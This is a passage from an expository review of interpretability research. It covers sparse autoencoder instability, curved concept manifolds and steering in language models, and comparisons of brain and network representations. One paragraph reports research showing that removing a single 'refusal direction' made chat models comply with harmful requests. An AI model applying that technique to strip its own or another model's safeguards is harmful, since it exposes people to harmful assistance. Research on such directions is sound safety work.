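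Researchers have made the most progress on the problem of seed dependence. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from the 16,384 features most likely to reappear. After brief training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE and did about as well on a standard set of tests. During that training, though, some of its features drifted towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that these directions help with reconstruction.

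Another approach orders the features and requires the first few to give a rough reconstruction by themselves, the first few hundred a better one, and so on. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which such an ordering made features more consistent between runs. The ordering should also discourage absorption. If "starts with S" is among the early features and "short" is not, the early features have to represent the S in "short" by themselves, so switching off "starts with S" would make their reconstruction worse. This depends on general features coming first, which training encourages but can't guarantee.

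None of this determines how large a dictionary should be. An ordered dictionary contains several sizes at once, but researchers still have to decide whether Einstein is one feature or six. In their November 2026 review, Barez and colleagues still list dead features, duplicates, absorption and instability across seeds among the failures of SAEs. They also distinguish pragmatic interpretability, which aims at particular safety tasks, from ambitious interpretability, which aims at a complete account of the mechanism. Pragmatic researchers can choose a dictionary size by trying several and checking the results against a probe. Researchers with the ambitious aim have no such test, because they need to know which dictionary, if any, matches the divisions that the network makes.

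## Is a concept one direction or a curved surface?

Bricken and colleagues thought that networks might represent some properties continuously. If a network represents temperature this way, for example, nothing in the network determines where one feature should end and the next begin, so a dictionary has no divisions to match. Neuroscientists have studied continuous representations for decades.

### Rings and maps in the brain

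Each head-direction cell fires most when the animal's head points in a particular direction. If we record a hundred of these cells, their firing rates at each moment give us a point in a hundred-dimensional space. As the animal turns full circle, the point travels along a closed loop. The loop is one-dimensional however many cells we record, because the angle of the head determines all the rates. In 2019 Rishidev Chaudhuri and colleagues found such a loop in recordings from mice without using measurements of the head's direction. The activity stayed on the loop during REM sleep, when the head wasn't turning.

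A representation manifold is the curve or surface that activity traces as a property varies continuously. John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky described place cells in the hippocampus in 1971. The activity of these cells traces a two-dimensional manifold as an animal moves around a room. Each cell fires in one part of the room, and the cells' areas overlap and together cover the floor, so the set of active cells indicates the animal's position.

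Interpretability researchers have mostly assumed something simpler, the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that each concept has one direction in activation space, and that the length of the activation vector along that direction gives the concept's strength. This is a natural way to represent how angry a sentence is, but not a compass heading. Like a single direction-tuned cell, a readout along one direction can't distinguish two headings equally far to either side of the one it responds to most. Two directions together determine the heading, but then the concept corresponds to a ring in the plane they span, rather than to either direction.

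### How many objects can a linear readout separate?

Manifolds also matter for recognizing objects. A dog produces a different activation vector from every angle and in every light, and together these vectors form the dog's manifold. A linear readout that recognizes dogs has to put the whole manifold on one side of a flat boundary. In *Classification and geometry of general perceptual manifolds* (2018), SueYeon Chung, Daniel Lee and Haim Sompolinsky calculated the capacity of a linear readout, which is the number of manifolds per neuron it can separate when each manifold has a random yes-or-no label.

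For single points the capacity is 2. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that a readout with N adjustable weights (counting the threshold as one) can sort P points in

2 × [C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N−1)]

ways, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, provided that the points have no special alignment. The tone-and-light task had four points and three adjustable numbers, which gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible sortings. When P is exactly 2N, the sum covers half of all the terms, so half of the sortings are possible. The change around this point is abrupt in large populations. With 100 weights, a readout can produce nearly every sorting of 150 points, half of those of 200 points, and fewer than one in a thousand of those of 250.

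If each point is stretched into a very long line, the boundary must run parallel to every line to avoid crossing it. Each line therefore imposes one condition on the weights, and P lines leave N − P weights free to sort the objects. Setting P = 2(N − P) gives a capacity of 2/3. If each object extends very far in D dimensions, the same argument gives 2/(1 + 2D).

Real manifolds have a limited size. Chung and colleagues summarize each one by an effective dimension D and a radius R, measured relative to the distance of its centre from the origin. When R√D is large,

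capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²)/D

With a radius of 1 and 100 dimensions, the capacity is about 0.02 objects per neuron, so a readout needs about 50 neurons per object. Halving the number of dimensions doubles the capacity to about 0.04, while halving the radius instead raises it to about 0.05.

In 2020 Uri Cohen and the same three researchers applied the theory to image classifiers such as AlexNet, treating each class of photographs as one manifold. Capacity rose through the layers, while the manifolds' radius and dimension fell and their centres became less correlated. These measures describe what a layer achieves without requiring an interpretation of any neuron. They are meant for variation that the network should discard, such as the angle from which a dog is photographed. With the days of the week, however, the network has to preserve the position along the manifold.

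### Days and months on a circle

The best-known language-model example comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), by Joshua Engels and colleagues. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering every combination of seven days and seven durations, and a similar set of 144 prompts about months. They then projected the activations for the starting day or month onto the two directions along which these varied most. In many layers, the days or months formed a circle in calendar order.

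To test whether the models used the circle, Engels and colleagues changed only a day's position in that plane and left the prompt alone. The answers shifted towards those for the new day, and in many layers the effect was nearly as strong as when they replaced the layer's whole activation. So later layers use this plane to determine the starting day.

A model may have such a circle without using it to calculate. Engels and colleagues also found circles in GPT-2, which could hardly do the tasks. The circle may simply reflect the training text, where "Monday" appears near "Sunday" and "Tuesday" more often than near other days.

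*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues, found that Llama 3.1 8B added months correctly every time when the answer fell within the same year, but only 55% of the time when it had to pass December. If the model added months by rotating around a circle, four months after November would be as easy as four months after January, since both are a turn of 120 degrees. Feucht and colleagues think the model instead adds ordinary numbers (11 + 4 = 15) and then struggles to subtract 12, which would explain the errors. On this account, the circle represents which month it is, but the model doesn't use it to do the addition.

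### Counting characters to break a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a 2025 paper by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a case in which a model does seem to compute with curves. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text whose lines have a fixed maximum width. To place a line break, the model has to compute the current line's length in characters, although its input consists of tokens.

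The model represents this count on a curve that winds through about six dimensions. A separate direction for each count up to 150 would take 150 dimensions. A single straight line would take only one, but a linear readout could then detect only whether the count was above or below a value such as 40, not whether it was close to 40. The curve is a compromise that gives neighbouring counts similar vectors and distant counts clearly different ones.

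Each of the researchers' dictionary features is active along one part of the curve, much as a place cell is active in one part of a room. Each feature covers a range of counts. The ranges overlap, and they are wider at higher counts. Animals' sense of number also becomes less precise for larger numbers.

The model represents the width of the earlier lines along a second curve, and some attention heads compare this width with the character count. An attention head scores pairs of tokens by how well a vector computed from one matches a vector computed from the other. These heads in effect rotate one curve relative to the other, so that the match is best when the count is a certain distance short of the line width. That distance differs between heads, and together the heads give a good estimate of how many characters remain in the line.

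The model then has to compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. It represents the two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so one weighted sum is enough to compare them. If 5 characters remain and the next word has 7, then 5 − 7 is negative and the model should start a new line.

Because the researchers knew the mechanism, they could build something like an optical illusion for the model, an experiment they would not have thought of from the features' labels alone. In files that list changes to computer code, the symbols "@@" mark positions, and some of the counting heads attend to them. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary text, those heads shifted their attention away from the previous line break, which disrupted the model's predictions.

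### A ring covered by eight features

Features like those in the line-break study raise a question about sparse autoencoders, whose features are single directions. Suppose the activation vectors lie on a ring, with the angle θ represented as (cos θ, sin θ), and an SAE has eight features with directions 45 degrees apart. Let the strength of each be

f = ReLU(6.03 × [cos(θ − preferred angle) − 0.834])

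The threshold of 0.834 keeps a feature silent unless the input is within about 33 degrees of its preferred angle. One or two features are then active at any point:

| Position on the ring | Feature at 0° | Feature at 45° | Position after reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0 | 0° |
| 15° | 0.79 | 0.19 | 8° |
| 22.5° | 0.54 | 0.54 | 22.5° |
| 30° | 0.19 | 0.79 | 37° |
| 45° | 0 | 1.00 | 45° |

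Each column of strengths is part of a tuning curve. The reconstruction is fairly accurate. Its errors are largest between the preferred angles and the midpoints.

Four features at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees with no threshold would reproduce the ring perfectly, with strengths given by the sizes of cos θ and sin θ. But two of them would be active at almost every angle, and the L1 penalty would average 1.27. With the eight local features, an average of 1.5 are active and the penalty is 0.99. Training an SAE with enough weight on sparseness will therefore favor the local features, and a larger dictionary can divide the ring more finely. With 360 features, a single active feature would locate the input to within half a degree. This is one way feature splitting can occur without reaching a natural smallest unit.

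If the ring stands for the time of day, someone who reads the features one by one will find accurate labels such as "around midnight" and "early morning", and may take them for eight separate concepts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, prove that one ReLU feature can pick out a set of examples if and only if the smallest convex shape around them doesn't touch the one around all the other examples. On a ring of seven days, "Monday" and "Monday to Wednesday" pass this test, but "Tuesday or Friday" fails. Local features can therefore be easy to read, which is partly why nobody who looks at only one of them would suspect a ring.

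The directions alone don't reliably reveal it either, because the features at 0 and 90 degrees have a similarity of 0, just like two unrelated features.

Steering with a single local feature also goes wrong. At position 0 the activation is (1, 0). Adding the 90-degree feature at a strength of 1 gives (1, 1), which is at 45 degrees and 41% too long. A higher strength brings the angle closer to 90 degrees but moves the activation further from the ring.

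### What happens to curves in Llama

Goodfire has made curved representations a major part of its research. Its *Neural Geometry Series* (2026) lists circles of weekdays, a surface of colours, and the tree of life in a model trained on genomes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (April 2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues tested what SAEs do to such shapes.

They distinguish three outcomes. In compact capture, a small fixed group of features spans the space containing the manifold, and the same group is active everywhere on it, like the four features without thresholds. In shattering, different features cover different parts of it and are rarely active together, much like the eight-feature ring. Dilution is in between, with many partly redundant features whose ranges overlap.

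To see when each occurs, the team built artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point combined several shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features and varied how many could be active at once. Compact capture was best at about four active features. The SAEs shattered the shapes when fewer features were active and diluted them when more were.

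The team then trained five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B activations from 500 million tokens. For each manifold, they picked the most useful features one at a time and measured how much of the manifold the chosen features could reconstruct together. The reconstruction kept improving well after there were more features than the manifold had dimensions, so on the whole the SAEs had diluted the manifolds, spreading each one across many features instead of capturing it compactly.

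Most of the SAEs learned some features that carried information about a year's decade and others that responded to its last digit, and so became active every ten years. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes a temperature feature labeled "Cold weather and its effects", which is active at one end of the temperature range, while a feature for extreme heat is active at the other.

Directions were a poor guide to which features belong together, so Bhalla and colleagues looked at which features were active together. They used the Ising model from physics to estimate whether two features have a direct tendency to be active together or separately, after allowing for how often each is active. On the ring, only neighbouring features are ever active together, which is enough to put the eight features in order. In Llama, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political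 bias. It also found a group that nobody had been looking for, a scale of how uncertain a scientific measurement is. The direct comparison with other methods covered only three manifolds, with three features each.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds could explain why SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, since a curve can be divided in many equally good ways. When they compared SAEs only on points from a given manifold, the SAEs agreed much better than their individual features did. But a simple ring can't account for the low overlap that Paulo and Belrose found with a similarity threshold of 0.7. If we rotate the eight features by any amount, each still has a similarity of at least 0.92 with its nearest counterpart. For manifolds to explain the low overlap, the divisions would have to be coarser or the surfaces would need more dimensions.

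### Steering along the curve

If a concept lies on a curve, steering in a straight line should move the activation through regions where activations don't normally occur. For example, if the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle with a radius of 1, the point halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre. Its distance from the days ranges from 0.81 to 1.22, so it isn't close to any of them. The point halfway along the curve lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, at the full radius.

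In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations over all questions with the same answer, such as Wednesday, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They did the same with the model's output probabilities. These also form a loop for the days of the week, because the model gives most of the remaining probability to the days next to the right answer.

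Distances along the first curve matched distances along the second better than straight-line distances did. The team then moved the activation step by step from one answer to another and measured how far the outputs strayed from the curve of normal outputs:

| Task | Match with output distances, along the curve | Match, straight line | Straying, along the curve | Straying, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
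| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday along the curve. On the straight route it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle it sometimes went to words that aren't days. In a small model that predicts video frames of a car in a valley, the straight route produced a blurred car, while the curved route showed it moving smoothly up the hill.

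Part of this advantage is built into the test, because the curve passes through the average activation for each answer, and those averages naturally produce normal outputs. The reverse experiment is more informative. The team started from a path along the curve of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without using the activation curve. For weekdays, the activations they found matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the match was much weaker, with an R² of 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the line.

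In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a continuous quantity. They gave the small model Llama 3.2 1B lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a bell curve. After about a hundred numbers, its predictions for the next one had roughly the right mean and spread. As the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700, the model's activations traced a smooth curve. Varying the spread produced another curve.

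A linear probe could distinguish neighbouring means, but the same probe worked less and less well on pairs further along the curve. So the mean was linearly readable everywhere, but the direction needed to read it changed along the curve.

The researchers then steered from a mean of 300 towards 500. Moving the activation halfway along a straight line towards 700 gave about the right mean but far too wide a spread. This might happen if the halfway activation averages the two predictions. Mixing a bell curve around 300 with one around 700, each with a standard deviation of 100, gives a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 224. Steering along the curve of activations kept the spread close to 100. A second method, which followed the probes' directions instead, preserved the spread only for part of the range. The experiment covers only numbers, and Sarfati and colleagues point out that continuous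 scales are harder to identify in ordinary language.

### Seven days or a continuous week?

A smooth curve can be drawn through the average activations for the seven days even if the model doesn't use the points in between. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that it does use them, because phrases such as "early morning" shifted a day's activation slightly towards the day before. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, October 2026) tested this more directly and concluded that the model represents the week as seven separate states arranged in a circle.

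They first moved the activation around the ring at constant speed in an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Activations in later layers hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days, so the response looked like a staircase. The change was smoother when the researchers steered in layer 28, close to the output, as Wurgaft and colleagues had done. The smooth transitions in the earlier study may therefore reflect how late layers turn activations into probabilities more than how the model represents the week.

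Next they looked for something that the gaps between days might represent. Clock times shifted the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of when a train would leave by about a minute at most, while steering by the same amount in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day almost entirely outside the plane of the week.

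Uncertainty about the day also left the gaps between days empty. When a prompt said that a flight left sometimes on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday, the activation moved inwards from one of the two days towards the centre, rather than sideways to a point between them. In ordinary web text, activations for the same day were widely scattered, mostly because the surrounding words shifted all seven days together. Subtracting this common shift left seven distinct clusters.

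The result is quite convincing for weekdays, which are discrete to begin with. Some of the staircase comes from the tokens for the names of the days, but it remained when the researchers excluded them. Gupta and colleagues did not test colours or other continuous quantities, and the means in Sarfati's experiment may well behave differently. Curved steering can still be useful, because a path from Monday to Thursday through Tuesday and Wednesday stays closer to normal activations than one through the middle, even if the model has nothing between the days.

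### When one direction is enough

Goodfire, which is the most committed to curved representations, accepts that many concepts don't need them. Its *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* says that adding a fixed vector works when the concept lies on a straight line, and the company still considers SAEs useful for breaking down activations.

A straight line is also a good approximation over short distances. Halfway along the line between two neighbouring days on the circle, the activation is 0.90 from the centre, compared with 0.22 halfway between Monday and Thursday. A small push in a fixed direction may therefore work well on a curve, but problems begin with larger pushes. It is not always obvious in advance which concepts will cause problems. Straight-line distances between ages were the worst match in Wurgaft and colleagues' comparison, even though ages run in a simple order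 from young to old.

Properties that are either present or absent are better candidates for a single direction. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found a single direction in each of 13 open chat models that controlled whether the model refused a request. Removing the direction made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. A year later Tom Wollschläger and colleagues reported that refusal has several such directions, and that whole cones of directions can control it. A single direction can thus be enough to change a model's behaviour, even when the model represents the concept in more than one dimension.

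## Do brains and artificial networks learn the same features?

Bricken and colleagues found that two language models trained on the same text learn many of the same features. If features depend on the world and the task more than on the particular network, brains might learn them too. But a brain and a network have different numbers of neurons, and nobody knows in advance which neuron in one corresponds to which in the other. Neuroscientists have therefore developed ways to compare whole populations of neurons.

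### Comparing distances

In 2008 Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini proposed representational similarity analysis (RSA), which can be used to compare a brain with an artificial network. Researchers present the same stimuli to both and calculate, within each system, how much the responses to each pair of stimuli differ. Then they correlate the two lists of differences.

Suppose one system has two neurons, another has three, and both see a cat, a dog and a car:

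| Stimulus | Responses in system 1 | Responses in system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (4, 1) | (2, 1, 1) |
| Dog | (4, 2) | (2, 1, 3) |
| Car | (1, 5) | (6, 4, 1) |

In system 1, the distance from cat to dog is 1, from cat to car 5, and from dog to car 4.2. In system 2, the distances are 2, 5 and 5.4. The correlation between the two lists is 0.96, so the systems arrange the three stimuli similarly. A real study needs far more distances. Kriegeskorte's group used 92 pictures, which gives 4,186 pairs, to compare cells in monkeys with brain scans of people. In both species, the responses separated animate from inanimate things.

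Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues brought to the study of artificial networks in 2019, uses similarities instead of distances. It begins by subtracting each neuron's average over all the stimuli. The similarity Kᵢⱼ of stimuli i and j in the first system is the product of a neuron's responses to them, added up over all its neurons. Lᵢⱼ is the same quantity in the second system. In its simplest, linear form,

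CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all i and j, including i = j. The result lies between 0 and 1, and for the three stimuli in the table it is 0.95.

### Predicting the brain from a network

An encoding model predicts the response of a cell, or of a small volume of a brain scan (a voxel), as a weighted sum of the network's activations:

response ≈ w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + … + b

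Researchers fit the weights on some stimuli and test the predictions on others. Even a perfect model could not predict noise, so they usually divide the score by a noise ceiling, which they estimate from how much the response varies across repeats of the same stimulus. If the predictions correlate with the data at 0.3 and the ceiling is 0.5, the normalized score is 0.6.

These measures differ in which changes to the network's activations affect their scores. The table also includes a stricter measure, which pairs each cell or voxel with the one network unit whose activity is most similar.

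| Measure | Effect of rotating the network's axes | Effect of doubling one unit's activity |
|---|---|---|
| RSA with ordinary distances | None | Changes the score |
| Linear CKA | None | Changes the score |
| Encoding model | None | None |
| Matching single units by correlation | Changes the score | None |

Neither change affects how well an encoding model fits, because its weights can undo both. Many studies penalize large weights, however, and then doubling a unit's activity has some effect. This flexibility makes encoding models good at finding shared information but poor at showing whether the brain and the network organize it alike. Prince and colleagues (2024), in *A Case for Sparse Positive Alignment of Neural Systems*, examined selectivity for faces and scenes and found that typical encoding analyses could not distinguish networks whose units were tuned like the brain's from networks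 whose units were not. They recommend allowing only a few weights, all of them positive, so that the model can't produce a face response by combining many unrelated units.

### From landmark results to harder tests

In 2014 Daniel Yamins, Ha Hong and colleagues compared a large number of image-recognition networks with cells in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaques, a late stage of vision important for recognizing objects. The better a network classified objects, the better it predicted the cells' responses. The last layer of the best network, which nobody had trained to resemble a brain, accounted for about half of the explainable variation in IT, and an intermediate layer best matched an earlier visual area, V4.

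Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported a similar pattern for language in 2021. Among 43 language models, those that better predicted the next word also better predicted the brain activity of people reading sentences. For some recordings, the best models predicted nearly 100% of the explainable variation.

Neither result has held up in its simplest form. In 2023 Drew Linsley and colleagues found that image classifiers had begun to model IT less well as they became more accurate. The near-perfect language scores depended partly on how researchers split the data into training and test sets. In one widely used set of brain scans, people read short passages one sentence at a time. Neighbouring sentences share a topic, and the scanner's signal changes slowly, so a model fitted on one sentence has an advantage when tested on the next. Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues showed in 2024 that,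 when sentences were shuffled between the two sets, a trivial predictor based only on closeness in time did better than the language models. Careful studies now hold out whole passages for testing.

Researchers have also begun to predict network activations from brain activity. A network with thousands of units might represent everything that a patch of cortex does and much more, so that it predicts the cortex well but is hard to predict from it. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) reports that shaping the geometry of a network's activations during training can substantially reduce this asymmetry, mainly by making the network easier to predict from the brain. The networks also used fewer dimensions. A network that predicts the brain well may therefore still have many features the brain lacks.

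### Does the match reach single units?

RSA, CKA and encoding models give the same result when the axes are rotated, so they can't show whether brains and networks divide information among their units in the same way. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) therefore matched the units directly in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*. If the axes were arbitrary, a random rotation would not worsen the match. They found that the same axes, which they call privileged, recur in different individuals, in image and sound networks of different designs, and between brains and networks that process the same sense.

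Suppose two networks each have one unit for fur and one for wheels, and the two features vary independently and by the same amount. Each unit correlates perfectly with its counterpart in the other network. If we rotate one network's axes by 45 degrees, each of its units mixes fur and wheels equally, and its best correlation with a unit in the other network falls to 0.71. The distances between stimuli don't change, so representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares those distances, would still give a perfect score.

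De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 12 language models in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. For each target, such as a voxel, they found the model unit that correlated with it most highly on one set of sentences, then measured the correlation on other sentences. They repeated this after random rotations, and again after the rotation that gave the best match.

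| Target | Correlation with original axes | After a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Units of other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Voxels, first reading experiment | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Voxels, second reading experiment | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The original axes did better in all 12 models in both experiments, but the effect is tiny. A correlation of 0.065 accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in a voxel's response, partly because the scans are noisy. The best rotation gave clearly higher correlations than the original axes for every target, so de Varda and colleagues call the axes "partially canonical". In sensory cortex and image networks, the original axes come much closer to matching the best rotation.

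The result is still surprising because the tests used the residual stream, whose coordinates have no built-in special status. In small Pythia models, the advantage of the original axes was close to zero before training and grew during training. De Varda and colleagues suspect the cause is Adam, a common training method that adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so treats the axes differently from other directions. MLP neurons, whose axes are privileged by design, might also pass their tuning on to the coordinates they write to.

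It is less clear why different systems would settle on the same axes. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proposes that the task forces them to, since a hard task has few good solutions. Khosla and colleagues also found that privileged axes have practical advantages, because fewer neurons need to be active and the next stage needs less wiring.

Much of this evidence comes from brain scans, where each voxel pools a huge number of neurons, so a voxel could behave like a network unit even if no single cell in it does. Recordings with finer resolution give a mixed picture. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* fitted encoding models to electrode recordings from people. In the fusiform gyrus, 41% of the visually responsive channels on the left and 44% on the right changed their response steadily along some axis of a network's feature space, such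 as natural to artificial objects. However, such an axis combines many of the network's units, so these channels need not match individual units.

*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes single cells in V4 whose responses rise gradually from one kind of image to a contrasting kind. The image network DINO has comparable axes with opposite meanings at the two ends, but they belong to populations of units rather than single units. The brain and the network may therefore share a feature but differ in whether one unit represents it. Zhou and Klindt compared two macaques and found no significant link between how readable a cell was and how well it matched a cell in the other animal. They had only 58 cells from one monkey and 110 from the other, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect.

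### Does superposition hide a better match?

If two networks pack the same features into too few neurons in different ways, their activations will look different even though they represent the same things. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, calculated how large this effect is. They assume n independent features that each network compresses into m neurons, using unrelated random directions. RSA (with inner products as the measure of similarity) and linear CKA then both come to roughly

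score ≈ m / (m + n)

Two networks that each represent the same 1,000 features in 250 neurons score only 0.2. Under the same theory, two networks that have a separate neuron for each of their 1,000 features but share only half of those features score 0.5. The second pair appears more similar despite sharing fewer features because it is less compressed.

If the conditions of compressed sensing hold, the compressed features can still be recovered, so comparing sparse autoencoder (SAE) features instead of neurons should reveal the true match. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, first tested this on pairs of toy networks that compressed 64 features. When the networks had 16 or 32 neurons, using SAE features sharply increased the match between units. In image classifiers trained from different random seeds, the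 match rose in the deep layers but fell in an intermediate layer of one network, ResNet50.

They then predicted the brain scans of four people from the Natural Scenes Dataset, each of whom saw 10,000 photographs three times. For the first person, using SAE features instead of the networks' neurons improved predictions of high-level visual cortex by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for a vision transformer. The other three people showed similar patterns. The SAEs had learned only from the networks, so they are less likely to have simply fitted the brain data.

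Even if sparse autoencoder (SAE) features predict brain responses better than a network's neurons do, the brain and the network may not share those features. An SAE has more features than the layer has neurons, and each feature is a nonlinear function of the layer's activations, which gives a regression more flexibility to fit the responses. Longon and colleagues controlled for this in their comparisons between networks by using SAEs with random weights, but they acknowledge that a trained SAE might still construct new representations instead of recovering existing ones. If two networks contain the same features, using SAE features for both should make prediction easier, but in their regressions this usually gave lower scores than using neurons. They attribute the lower scores to the combined reconstruction errors of the two SAEs.

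In Liu and colleagues' test on the image models DINO and CLIP, one network's SAE features usually predicted the other network better than the first network's raw activations did, as the theory predicts. But the researchers had trained the SAEs partly to reconstruct each network's activations from the other's, so some of the improvement may come from that training.

Privileged axes also limit how much superposition can hide the alignment between two networks, since the calculation assumes that the networks arrange their features in unrelated ways. To the extent that networks converge on similar axes, their raw activations will already show most of the match. Nobody has yet measured the relative size of these two effects between a brain and a network.

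### Sparse autoencoders return to the brain

Researchers have also applied dictionary methods to brain recordings. The main obstacle is a shortage of data. Bricken and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder (SAE) on 8 billion activation vectors. Longon and colleagues used brain scans from people who had each seen only 10,000 photographs, and they considered it impractical to train reliable SAEs on the voxels.

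Simpler methods need less data. In 2022 Meenakshi Khosla, Apurva Ratan Murty and Nancy Kanwisher described the voxels' responses to thousands of photographs as sums of a few components, without specifying categories in advance. They found components for faces, places, bodies and written words. Neuroscientists already knew of brain regions selective for all four, so this was a good check on the method. They also found a component for food, which they had not expected. Colour, shape and texture did not explain the response. A computational model of the component, tested on a very large number of images, still responded more strongly to food than to other things matched in appearance. Together, these checks support the food component more strongly than a readable label would.

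In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) looked for directions that are easier to interpret than single neurons. They scored interpretability automatically, imitating a task in which people see the images that activate a unit most and least, then decide which of two new images activates it more. In image networks, directions from an SAE scored higher than neurons, but K-means, an old method that sorts activation vectors into clusters, scored higher still. The advantage over single neurons largely held in three sets of recordings from visual areas of the brain. The team took this as a hint that brains may use superposition, but the same advantage would appear without superposition if the features lay along axes rotated relative to the neurons.

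*Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) adds an SAE to a transformer that decodes what a mouse is seeing from recordings of its visual cortex. Some SAE features responded to the orientation of the stimulus, and others to the mouse's genetic background. Ablating the features for a property impaired the transformer's handling of that property. This shows that the decoder uses these features, but it can't show that the mouse's brain does. A feature for genetic background, for example, reflects how recordings differ between animals rather than anything the mouse sees.

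### Grid cells and the choices behind them

Researchers often take similarity between a brain and a network as a sign that the task the network was trained on explains the brain's code. Grid cells became the main test of that inference. May-Britt and Edvard Moser's group described these cells in 2005. They are in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, and each one fires when the animal is at any of many places that form a regular triangular pattern across a room. In 2018 two groups reported that networks developed similar units when they learned to keep track of position from their own movements, a task called path integration.

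Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete tested how reliably grid cells emerge in networks trained on path integration. They trained more than 11,000 networks and reported in 2022 that nearly 90% learned the task. Only about 10% of those had anything like grid cells, even counting networks with a single such unit. Networks trained to output their position as coordinates did not develop grids. Grids appeared when the output had to match artificial place cells that were active near one location and suppressed in a ring around it, provided the width of this pattern was suitable. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that real place cells don't look like this, and that researchers who chose these targets had in effect built the grids in.

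Ben Sorscher and colleagues, whose earlier work was among the studies criticized, replied that their theory had already predicted when grids should appear. A network with limited capacity does best by building its outputs from the waves that account for most of their variation. If the outputs are simple bumps of activity, these are the longest waves, which give no regular spacing. Adding a ring of suppressed activity around each bump cancels out the long waves and leaves one wavelength dominant. If the units can't have negative activity, the best combination is three waves at 60 degrees to one another, which add up to a triangular grid. On this view, grids should not have been expected in most of the 11,000 networks.

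Schaeffer's group answered in 2023 that this confirmed their point. The two sides agree on much of what happens in the simulations. Path integration alone is not enough to produce grid cells, but path integration with the right targets often is. The theory explains why those targets work, but not why the brain would have them. A network's resemblance to the brain under one set of design choices is therefore weak evidence for a claim about the task, unless the resemblance holds under other reasonable choices or there are independent reasons for the ones made.

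### Good predictions from the wrong features

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, who had earlier challenged the case for distributed codes, argued more broadly with colleagues in 2023 that a network can predict brain activity well by using features that are merely correlated with the ones the brain uses. In photographs, animals tend to have fur and rounded shapes, while vehicles tend to have shiny surfaces and straight edges. A system that represents only texture and one that represents only shape would therefore both group animals together and vehicles together, and the two systems would appear very similar under representational similarity analysis (RSA). Bowers and colleagues want researchers to rely less on scores for ordinary photographs and more on experiments that change one property at a time.

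James DiCarlo, Daniel Yamins and others replied that networks are still the best available models that can make a prediction for any image, and that researchers can add the experiments Bowers wants to the benchmarks used to compare models. Adding them is a reasonable way to improve the models, but it doesn't justify inferring from a network's existing high score that it shares features with the brain.

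*Representation biases* (2025) points out that two systems can also get a high similarity score when they share only some features, because networks often represent simple features much more strongly than complex ones. For example, a network might represent a simple feature three times as strongly as a complex one that varies independently of it. A second network with only the simple feature would have a linear CKA of 0.99 with the first, even if half of the first network's decisions depend on the complex feature.

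In some newer studies, researchers therefore examine which features the systems share. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues broke down human similarity judgements and a network's activations into comparable dimensions. Visual properties dominated in the network far more than in people, for whom meaning mattered more.

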